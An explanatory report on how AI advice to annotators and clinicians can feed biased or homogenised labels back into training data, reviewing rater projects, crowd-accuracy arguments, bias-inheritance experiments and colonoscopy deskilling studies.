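# Feedback loops when AI advisers shape the people who supply training data

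## How advice to annotators can return as training data

AI systems learn much of what they do from recorded human judgement. Developers pay people to sort pictures into categories, outline tumours on scans and rate chatbots' answers, then train new systems on the results. An annotator here means anyone whose labels, ratings, texts or recorded decisions developers collect as data, including both a crowd worker who earns a few cents per item and a hospital physician whose diagnoses go into a database.

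Many annotators now have access to an AI system while they work, either through suggestions in the annotation software or through a chatbot in another window. Either system acts as an adviser model, one that gives a person a suggestion, critique or answer before or while that person judges. If the advice changes what the annotator records, and a developer trains the next model on that record, some of the older model's output reaches the newer one through the annotator. If the newer model then advises annotators, this creates a feedback loop, which can pass on good advice as easily as bad.

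### What developers do with human judgement

In supervised training, a developer gives a model many inputs, each paired with an annotator's answer (the label), and adjusts the model until it reproduces those answers. For example, a model that detects fractures learns from X-rays on which radiologists have marked the breaks. If the radiologists all tend to miss one kind of break, the model learns to miss it too.

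Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so developers also ask annotators to compare or score several answers to the same request. They use these judgements, known as preference data, to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an answer. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards the kinds that score well. A limited number of human ratings therefore shapes training on a far larger number of answers that no person reads, and a slant that the annotators share can spread to many of the chatbot's answers.

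The third use is evaluation, in which developers compare a model's output with reference answers from people. Advice to those people can distort the comparison without changing the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled texts for subjective tasks, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. The researchers then scored the same model against the assisted labels and against labels from an unassisted crowd. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the right labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. For some labels, the score was as much as 0.56 higher against the assisted labels.

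### One rater's task

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September news report that draws on leaked documents, describes a project in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, without the username but sometimes with a summary of the user's past requests. According to Punto Informatico, the contractor then sums up in one sentence what the user wants and compares four answers generated by ChatGPT. The contractor must note at least three points on which the answers match or miss the behaviour OpenAI wants, score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and write a justification. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google also have people review some users' conversations.

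Much of what these contractors judge is a matter of taste. One guide Cox saw specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that raters look out for flattery, emojis and a patronising tone, and flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts. Punto Informatico, however, reports that they take more care over medical, legal or financial answers without sources. One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

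A contractor who cannot decide between a 4 and a 5 could ask a chatbot which answer is better, or have it write the justification. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's projects forbid this and that contractors have lost their work over it. Other annotation projects give annotators an adviser model to use.

### The four links

Suppose a rater on such a project consults a chatbot that is biased toward long answers. Four things have to happen for that bias to reach the next model.

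1. Advice changes an answer. The rater had leaned towards the short reply, reads the chatbot's verdict and gives the long one a 6. This is immediate influence. Researchers measure it by comparing assisted labels, which annotators give after seeing the adviser's output on an item, with unassisted labels on the same items.
2. Advice changes later unaided judgement. A week afterwards, with no chatbot open, the rater scores long replies higher than before. This is carry-over, and only a test without the adviser can reveal it, preferably alongside a comparison group that never had one.
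3. The altered judgements enter a dataset. They need not: a project may discard assisted labels, or take the majority among several raters, in which case one swayed rater makes no difference. Researchers who want to test this link have to follow the labels through the project's own filters.
4. The dataset changes the next model. A reward model that has learned from the scores now favours length, and the chatbot grows wordier. The clean test is to train one model on labels from advised annotators and another on labels from unadvised annotators, and compare the two.

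Advice can enter a dataset directly through assisted labels, or through carry-over, when it still influences the labels annotators later give on their own. The most obvious precaution is to record when annotators saw advice and remove every assisted label, but this misses carry-over because the later labels appear unaffected.

Most studies test one or two of these links. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), for instance, tests only immediate influence. Its annotators corrected labels pre-filled by an AI system, and annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of the wrong labels uncorrected. The sceptics changed more labels, including some that had been right, but were still more accurate overall. More than half of the annotators had not answered the survey on attitudes, so this comparison rests on a minority. The experiment did not examine what a model would have learned from either group's labels.

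Engineers sometimes build this feedback loop on purpose because it saves labour. In the *ImageInWords* (2024) procedure for collecting detailed image descriptions, a model drafts a description, annotators correct and extend it, and the developers retrain the model on the corrected texts so that the next annotators start from a better draft. The paper warns that annotators may save effort by relying on the drafts more than intended. This complicates its proposal to gauge the model's quality by how much annotators change, because fewer changes could mean that the drafts have improved or that the annotators have stopped looking carefully. *CALICO* (2026), an annotation system, uses a shorter loop without retraining. A model drafts the labels, experts comment on its mistakes, and the system turns their comments into rules that it adds to the model's instructions once a user has approved the change.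 The experts see the drafts before they comment, so the drafts could influence their comments too.

A working system of this sort shows that the path exists, but not that errors travel along it, let alone grow. Separate evidence for each link does not settle that either, because people who are swayed by advice in a psychology experiment may work under quite different conditions from people whose labels train a commercial model. Any assessment of a case should therefore first identify which of the four links its researchers tested.

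### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs as successive generations of models train on model-generated data. A paper in *Nature* found that using such data indiscriminately can remove information that the original data contained, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. In model collapse, the output enters the training data without passing through a person.

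*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) formally models this direct route. A developer trains a first model on *n* human-labelled examples. Each later round adds *m* new examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the latest model, and the developer retrains on the whole dataset. After *t* rounds the dataset holds *n* + *tm* human labels and *tk* model labels, so the share of model labels approaches *k*/(*m* + *k*). With 20 human labels and 80 model labels per round, that limit is 80 per cent. In the paper's experiments, retraining on the growing dataset made classifiers more accurate but also more biased.

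The formal model assumes that the *m* human labels come from the same distribution in every round, unaffected by the system. Advice to annotators undermines this assumption. If annotators consult the latest AI model, their labels drift towards its output, so the fresh human labels that were meant to keep the dataset stable shift too.

The two routes meet when an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged. The dataset records the label as human, but all of its content came from the model, so in the arithmetic one of the *m* has become one of the *k*. Other uses of advice fall between this extreme and wholly unaided judgement, from a glance that doesn't change the annotator's answer to a light edit of the chatbot's finished draft.

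### Accuracy and independence

Advice to annotators often makes their labels better. If it only made them worse, developers would notice and stop giving it, and the feedback loop would matter little. But advice can improve one good quality of a set of labels while reducing another.

Good labels are accurate, meaning close to the truth, and independent, meaning that one annotator's error doesn't help predict another's. Independence is valuable because random errors in separate opinions, unlike errors that everyone shares, tend to offset one another. This brings the average of the opinions closer to the true value, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains.

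Advice can make every annotator more accurate while making their average label less accurate. In an invented example, four annotators estimate the age of a man in a photograph, who is 50. Unaided, they write 38, 42, 60 and 64. Each is off by at least eight years, but the errors nearly cancel and the average is 51. An adviser model then shows all four its estimate of 56, and they revise their answers to 53, 55, 57 and 59. Each answer is now closer to the man's true age, but the average has risen to 56. A model that learns to reproduce the average label would now be off by six years on this face instead of one.

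The squared error of a group's average always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers, which measures their diversity. In the example, this gives 126 − 125 = 1 without advice and 41 − 5 = 36 with it. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) shows that a group becomes more accurate if its diversity falls more slowly than the average error of its members. Here the advice reduced average error by 85 but diversity by 120, so the group became less accurate. If the adviser had said 50, the group would have become more accurate.

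In a discussion of forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that adviser models differ from the ways people have always influenced one another because many individuals privately consult a single authoritative source that is always available. If ten annotators all ask the same model, they pick up one set of mistakes instead of the ten different sets they would pick up by each asking a different colleague. Because they ask in private, the finished labels don't show that the mistakes have a common source.

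Medical studies show that AI advice can make readers more accurate and also lead the same readers to repeat the AI's errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI support raised readers' AUC (the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case above a normal one) from 68.9 to 90.0 per cent. Agreement between readers rose from 26 to 72 per cent. Part of that increase came from better accuracy, since readers who are right agree with each other. But where the AI had missed an abnormality, readers followed it 70 per cent of the time. Annotation projects commonly treat agreement as a sign of good labels, so they would tend to accept these errors.

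Radiologists do not always accept an AI's advice. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists who looked for fractures in children with brittle bone disease also agreed with each other more when they had AI help, with agreement per examination rising from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But in 86 instances five or more of them disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of these. The count leaves out any AI mistakes that most of the radiologists accepted.

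Advice can also make people more accurate while making their errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, and varied when the novices had AI help. Those who had it during training became more accurate, both with the AI and later without it, but they shared more errors than novices who had it only while diagnosing. In a second experiment, help during an earlier round of diagnoses improved the novices' later unaided work and reduced the errors they shared. The experiments cover only the first two links, but they are evidence against the assumption that an adviser must make people think alike.

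*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same AI output, drawing on ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks ranging from identifying skin cancer to detecting fake videos. In the first, people saw the AI's answer and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI judged independently, and a second unaided person broke the tie if they disagreed. Independent judgement was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points on average, even though advised people did better than people on their own. It required the second person in between 22 and 49 per cent of cases. It was also about 12 points less accurate than advice on the cases that the AI got wrong, but more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated these results by recombining recorded decisions, and did not train a model on the decisions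 afterwards.

All of these comparisons rely on a known right answer, such as a confirmed diagnosis, but preference data often has none. Microsoft tells the contractors who rate images from its Copilot assistant to go by their gut reaction, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images*. Raters also can't look up whether a reply is "appropriately warm". If a rater comes to prefer long answers after months of a chatbot's advice, no one can point to a mistake. The only remaining standard is what raters would have preferred without that advice, and a developer can learn this only by collecting some ratings made without it.

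## A laboratory loop: people, a biased classifier and judgements of faces

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested several of the four links in one series of experiments with 1,401 participants. They collected labels from one group of people, trained a model on them, and then measured how the model's answers affected the judgement of another group. The researchers controlled the right answer in most tasks, so they could tell a biased judgement from an unusual one.

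### From labels to a network to new participants

In the first experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and the participant then said whether the faces looked, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 blends between one person's sad and happy expressions, numbered from 1 (fully sad) to 50 (fully happy). An array counted as "more sad" if its average number fell below 25.5. The researchers gave every array a counterpart with the opposite balance of emotions, so exactly half the arrays were more sad.

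Glickman and Sharot coded "more sad" as 1 and "more happy" as 0, and defined bias as

bias = (1/*n*) Σ *C*ᵢ − 0.5

where *C*ᵢ is the answer to array *i* and *n* is the number of answers. Someone who answers "more sad" on 70 per cent of the arrays has a bias of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Bias in this sense is different from inaccuracy. A person who misjudges a third of the sad arrays and a third of the happy ones makes many mistakes but has no bias.

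The participants answered "more sad" on 53 per cent of arrays, a bias of 3 points. Much of this bias came from the first quarter of the task, when the figure was 57 per cent. Over the rest it was 52 per cent, so the labels would have had a bias of about 2 points if the researchers had discarded the first quarter as practice.

They trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on all 5,000 answers. They tested the network on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. It classified 65 per cent as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15.

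Another 50 people then judged 150 arrays on their own. They too leaned slightly towards "more sad" at first, but the bias disappeared with practice, and they gave that answer 49.9 per cent of the time over the whole period. For the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change their own. They changed their answers on 33 per cent of the arrays where the network disagreed with them. In a supplementary experiment, people with no partner changed their answers on 4 per cent of arrays.

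This switching is immediate influence. Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the first answers, which participants gave before they saw the network's judgement of that array. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose to 56.3 per cent across the six blocks, with 50.7 per cent in the first block and 61.4 per cent in the last. Participants could not have copied these answers from the network, so the rise is carry-over, although only from one array to the next within the experiment.

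A developer who recorded the final answers would collect both effects. If participants switched equally often in each direction, switching closed about a third of the 9-point gap between their first answers and the network's, so about 59 per cent of their final answers would have been "more sad". That is roughly 9 points above baseline, and about 6 of those points were already in the first answers. Recording only the answers participants gave before seeing the advice would therefore have removed about a third of the distortion.

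### Why the network exaggerated the bias

The network's bias differed from the 3-point bias in its training labels. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained it on four different sets of labels.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were right | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point | 96% |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points | 94% |
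| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points | 66% |
| Random, with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points | 50% |

The same bias had very different effects depending on how noisy the labels were, because the network must give one answer for each array and training adjusts it to match the labels as often as possible. It does best by always giving the more probable label, even if the margin is tiny.

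The random labels were unrelated to the faces, so every array had a 53 per cent chance of being labelled "more sad". The trained network classified every array as more sad, which matches 53 per cent of the labels. Answering "more sad" at random on 53 per cent of arrays would have reproduced the original bias but matched only 50.2 per cent of the labels (0.53² + 0.47²).

With the nearly correct labels, an array's faces almost determine its label. Only 6 per cent of the labels on happier arrays are switched, so "more happy" is still by far the better guess for those arrays. The participants' answers fall between these extremes. People could usually tell when the faces were clearly sad or clearly happy. Near the midpoint they were almost guessing but chose "more sad" slightly more often, so a network that always picks the likelier label would always answer "more sad" there.

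Majority voting can also amplify a bias that all the annotators share. If five annotators judge an ambiguous array independently and each has a 53 per cent chance of answering "more sad", the majority will answer "more sad" 56 per cent of the time.

The network was more accurate than the people who had trained it, classifying 66 per cent of arrays correctly compared with their 63 per cent. A developer who checked only accuracy, the usual measure, would have seen a small improvement and missed a fivefold increase in bias.

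Other researchers had already found that models can exaggerate patterns in their training data. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) cite a set of images in which women were twice as likely as men to be the person cooking, but five times as likely in a model's predictions. They also calculated how much the best possible classifier exaggerates in a simplified case with two classes whose features follow normal distributions. If three-quarters of the examples belong to one class and the two classes' average features lie only half a standard deviation apart, the classifier picks the larger class almost every time. Any correction for this bias would make it match fewer labels. A developer who checks a model only against more labels from the same annotators therefore has a reason to leave the bias in place.

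This explains only part of the jump from 3 points to 15. The network matched the participants' labels 69 per cent of the time. According to a formula that Leino and colleagues derive, if 53 per cent of labels are on one side, the best classifier with that success rate would choose that side about 55 per cent of the time, whereas the network chose it 65 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the face experiment doesn't meet the formula's assumptions exactly. Leino and colleagues also describe a second cause, which may have contributed. When training data are limited, gradient descent, the standard method of training such models, gives too much weight to features that only weakly predict the label. If more of these features point towards one class than the other, the model chooses that class too often. This excess shrinks as the training data grow.

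The amount of exaggeration will therefore differ between models. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found that it varied with a model's accuracy, capacity, overconfidence and amount of training data, and that it could change greatly during training. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, still describe the theoretical foundations of bias amplification as poorly understood. Glickman and Sharot got similar results from networks with other designs, but there is no reason to expect exaggeration by a factor of five elsewhere.

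### Human partners and false descriptions

People also learn from one another, so Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with human partners in place of the network. Fifty people saw 100 arrays with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays themselves. They answered "more sad" on 55 per cent of these, not significantly more than the first group. The researchers then showed this second group's answers to 50 new participants, whose first answers barely changed from their baseline.

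In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about where the answers came from. One group believed that the network's answers came from another participant, and the other believed that people's answers came from an AI.

| Who produced the answers | Who participants thought produced them | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
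| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another participant | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another participant | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

How often participants switched their answers depended mainly on whether they believed the advice came from an AI. When they did, they switched almost as often after seeing other people's answers as after seeing the network's. But they learned less than half as much bias from people's answers. A project that tracked how often its annotators change their answers after advice could therefore badly misjudge how much the advice affects their later work.

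Both the actual source of the answers and the description of that source affected how the bias developed over time. The effect of the description is easier to interpret, because participants saw the same kind of answers under two names. The effect of the source is less clear, because the network had a bias of 15 points, the human partners had a bias of 5, and no group met human partners as biased as the network. The supposed other participant was also a composite of six answers from each of 50 people. A single colleague as consistent and as biased as the network might have influenced participants just as much. The experiment shows that this AI had more influence than these people, and that part of the difference came from calling it an AI.

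Even the effect of describing advice as coming from an AI or from humans may not hold for other tasks. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether faces were real or synthetic, and gave them guidance that supposedly came from either an AI or humans. On average, participants agreed with the "AI" guidance on 48.4 of 80 faces and with the "human" guidance on 46.9, not a significant difference.

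The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Pearson and colleagues showed the guidance alongside the face, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants gave their own answer first. Half of Pearson and colleagues' guidance was also wrong, and participants followed that half far less often, so they evidently could judge the guidance to some extent for themselves. The study measured only immediate influence, which leaves open whether people would learn a bias faster from an adviser they believe to be an AI.

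### Accurate, biased and noisy advisers

The network in the first experiment had learned its bias from people who shared it. For the second experiment, Glickman and Sharot wanted participants with no bias of their own, so that any bias had to come from the adviser. They showed 120 people a cloud of 100 moving dots for one second and asked what percentage had moved from left to right. After 30 trials alone, each participant did 30 trials with each of three algorithms in turn.

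The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one gave a figure that was too high by an average of 25 points. The noisy one was wrong by about the same amount, but its errors went in both directions. On each trial, participants made their own estimate and then chose how much weight to give it relative to the algorithm's in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after choosing the weight, so they had to base that choice on their experience of the algorithm in earlier trials.

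Working alone, participants overestimated the movement to the right by 0.6 points on average. In their own estimates, this error rose to 2.7 points with the biased algorithm. With the noisy algorithm it was 1.2 points, not significantly different from working alone. Participants therefore picked up a consistent error but not a random one of the same size. The effect was small, about 2 points from an adviser that was off by 25, but it grew with exposure. In a follow-up experiment, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks, and the effect averaged 5 points, increasing by about one point per block.

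The accurate algorithm improved people's judgement. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and in a follow-up with five blocks it fell by 3.6 points. Participants gave their estimates before they saw the algorithm's, so they had become better at the task itself.

The same kind of learning could explain both the improvement and the bias. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) explains that being told the correct answer after each case helps people assess their own accuracy and an AI's. Glickman and Sharot describe no such feedback in their experiments. The algorithm's estimate was the closest thing participants had to a correction, and someone who treats it as one will become more accurate if the algorithm is accurate and more biased if it is biased. Glickman and Sharot note that learning from an AI may be rational for people who believe it is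 better at the task. Many annotators also have no correct answer to check against, because the label they enter is often the only one on record.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced them, and gave the accurate algorithm the highest ratings. Their ratings for the biased and noisy algorithms did not differ significantly, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates to one side. They seem not to have noticed this shift.

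Glickman and Sharot also conclude that the biased algorithm had just as much influence as the accurate one, and that participants underestimated its influence. This is less certain because it requires comparing changes in bias with changes in error on a common scale. One of their two methods divides each person's change in bias by their baseline bias. The average baseline bias was only 0.6 points, and dividing by numbers close to zero gives unstable results. The other method expresses each person's changes relative to how much that person varied across the three algorithms, which removes much of the information about the effects' absolute size.

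### Generated pictures and social judgements

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular system that generates images from written descriptions. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager and had 30 observers classify the results. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the images, although men of all ethnicities make up about 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States.

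Participants saw six faces at a time (a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and black) and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times. Half of the 100 participants then saw 100 sets of three generated images, each for 1.5 seconds, while the others saw fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the original task. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 per cent among those who had seen the generated images, and fell from 28 to 27 per cent in the other group.

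This result is closer to everyday use of AI but harder to interpret. The question has no right answer for any given set of faces, so the researchers could measure whether people's choices changed but not whether they became less accurate. They also told participants that the images showed financial managers. Some participants may have taken the images as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted, and a comparison with fractals cannot rule that out.

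Advice can also push social judgements in the opposite direction. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments with 782 people, who chose character traits to describe strangers' faces, first alone and then with what they believed were an AI's recommendations. People's choices became more stereotyped when the recommendations matched gender stereotypes. Recommendations that went against the stereotypes eliminated the original bias and even reversed it, although they were less influential. Participants could see the recommendations while choosing, so the experiments measured immediate influence and not whether it carried over to later choices made without advice.

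### How far the result reaches

Glickman and Sharot tested only part of what they call a feedback loop. Their procedure ends with the last group's answers, and they describe no second network trained on those answers. The network's training labels came from people who had received no AI advice. The first experiment therefore covers the first two links, and it also shows that a model can exaggerate a bias in its training labels. It does not show what a model learns from people whom an earlier model has influenced.

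The last group gave 7,500 answers before working with the network and 15,000 first answers while working with it, so their answers could be used to compare networks trained on unadvised and advised labels directly. The result is hard to predict. The later labels were more biased, which should make a network trained on them worse. But if working with the network also made people's answers more consistent, the labels would be less noisy, and the new network might exaggerate the bias less than the original one did. The effect over many rounds is even harder to predict.

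The participants had much in common with crowd workers who label data. Glickman and Sharot recruited them through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them £7.50 to £9 an hour, plus bonuses in the first two experiments, for quick judgements about images. But they saw each array of faces for only half a second, whereas a radiologist can go back to a scan. People who are close to guessing have little reason to stick to their own answer. It is still notable that they switched to the network's answer in a third of disagreements, when the network was only slightly more accurate than the first group had been. Their exposure to the network was also short, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

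Collins (2025) argues in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that readers should give new results in this field little weight until independent teams have replicated them in preregistered studies, with methods and analyses fixed in advance. He found open data for fewer than one in ten of the papers he had read. Glickman and Sharot have published their data and found the same effects again in follow-up experiments with moving dots and generated images. These follow-ups make a chance result less likely, but the same team ran them.

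The experiments by Allan and Pearson and their colleagues use different tasks and do not train a model on people's labels, so neither replicates the whole chain. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) supports the human side of the chain more directly. Its participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from the proportions of dark and light cells in pictures of tissue, helped by a simulated AI that made systematic errors. The rule was explicit, and people in an earlier version of the task could apply it well unaided. Participants still acquired the AI's bias, so the effect isn't limited to images that people can barely make out.

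Vicente and Matute also tested Glickman and Sharot's suggestion of making people more aware of possible bias. Telling participants that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time made them less likely to follow its errors and acquire its bias than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. Even so, in the third experiment, people who had the AI's help made more errors than those who worked without it.

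## What remains in people's judgement after the adviser is removed

Annotators may keep making an adviser model's mistakes after they stop using it. They may also be deskilled, meaning that they have lost some of their ability because the AI did part of the work. Deskilled annotators are less accurate, but their errors need not resemble the AI's. For example, a radiologist who relied on an AI to find small tumours might, without it, miss tumours that it would have found.

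### A bias that outlasts the AI

Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up a bias from a network whose answers they saw throughout the task. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, removed the adviser. In three experiments, 565 people did an earlier version of the task that the researchers later used to test warnings about AI errors. Each simulated tissue sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. A sample was positive for a fictitious disease if it had more dark cells than light ones, though half of the participants learned the opposite rule, to rule out any effect of the colours. Participants first had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

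Some participants then saw a simulated AI's classification above each sample. The samples came in six mixtures, ranging from 80 per cent dark cells to 20 per cent. The AI was always right about five of the mixtures, but it always wrongly classified the 40/60 samples (40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light) as positive. These samples were harder than most of the others, but participants without the AI misclassified only about 6 per cent of them.

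The first experiment tested only immediate influence. Among 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's verdicts misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for those who did not.

The other two experiments, with participants recruited online, added a phase without the AI. In Experiment 2, 199 people judged 60 samples, with about half of the people using the AI's help, and then everyone judged 25 more alone. In Experiment 3, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Some started with the AI and others without it, and the instructions stated when it was on or off. The table gives the share of 40/60 samples that each group misclassified.

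| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI first | 35% with the AI | 18% alone |
| Experiment 2, never any AI | 6% alone | 5% alone |
| Experiment 3, AI first | 37% with the AI | 33% alone |
| Experiment 3, AI second | 7% alone | 37% with the AI |

In Experiment 2, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was on, and 13 of those points remained once it was off. In Experiment 3, almost all of the effect remained. People who had finished working with the AI misclassified 33 per cent of these samples on their own, compared with 7 per cent for people who had not yet encountered it. It is unclear why so much more of the bias remained in Experiment 3.

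Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the carry-over. People may need time to start examining the samples again after letting the AI do it for them, or they may have learned a new rule from its verdicts. If they only needed time, they should have made fewer errors as the unaided phase of Experiment 3 went on, but they did not.

Answers on a different kind of sample also suggest that people had learned a new rule. In the unaided phases, some samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, a case that the instructions did not cover and the AI had never judged. In Experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI called 58 per cent of these samples positive, compared with 43 per cent among those who had not. In Experiment 3 the figures were 74 and 53 per cent. This pattern is consistent with people having concluded from the AI's verdicts that a sample is negative only when light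 cells clearly predominate.

Most participants who used the AI said they had noticed its errors (58 per cent in Experiment 2 and 81 per cent in Experiment 3). Noticing errors did not protect them, and neither did practice beforehand. The error rate of participants who began alone rose from 7 to 37 per cent once they saw the AI's advice, although Vicente and Matute had expected them to resist its errors.

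The experiments don't show how long the bias lasts. The paper refers to a long-term influence, but the unaided phase came directly after the assisted one. Vicente and Matute also don't mention telling participants the right answers during the main task, and such feedback might have corrected them. Error rates varied widely between people. In the unaided phase of Experiment 3, they averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some participants evidently repeated the AI's mistake on most of these samples while others hardly ever did. A project could find annotators who repeat the AI's mistakes by testing them on a few items with known answers, provided that the AI had been wrong on those items.

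### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Experts with decades of practice might be harder to influence than people who learned a rule a few minutes ago. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

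Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off, so doctors still did about half of their examinations unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

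The study shows that unaided examinations found adenomas less often after AI was introduced. It cannot show that the AI caused this, because it had no comparison centres without AI over the same six months. The on/off schedule allows a fair comparison between assisted and unaided examinations in the later period, but not between the earlier and later periods.

A detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, and the patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of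 finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the centres introduced AI. But they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from older ones, and they did not know why 37 per cent of patients were examined.

The examinations with AI found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of patients. The same centres had a higher rate without AI a few months earlier, even though a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. The later rates with and without AI could both be low because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had become less attentive whether or not the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it had already become worse through using it on other patients.

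The drop was also uneven, at about 12 points in the centre with the highest initial rate, 8 in the next highest, and 4 and 1 in the other two. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average by themselves, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large drops. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

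In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested other explanations. The near doubling of examinations could have tired the doctors or left them less time for each one. This is uncertain because the count covers only diagnostic examinations, and the extra ones filled time previously spent on screening. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. A changed habit would affect a dataset in much the same way as a lost skill while it lasted, but it should be easier to reverse.

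Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In their view, when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other things, which does harm only if no one preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off and measure performance with and without it separately. However, the Polish doctors were already doing about half of their diagnostic examinations without AI, so if the decline was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

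Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which does not require a laboratory result.

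| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

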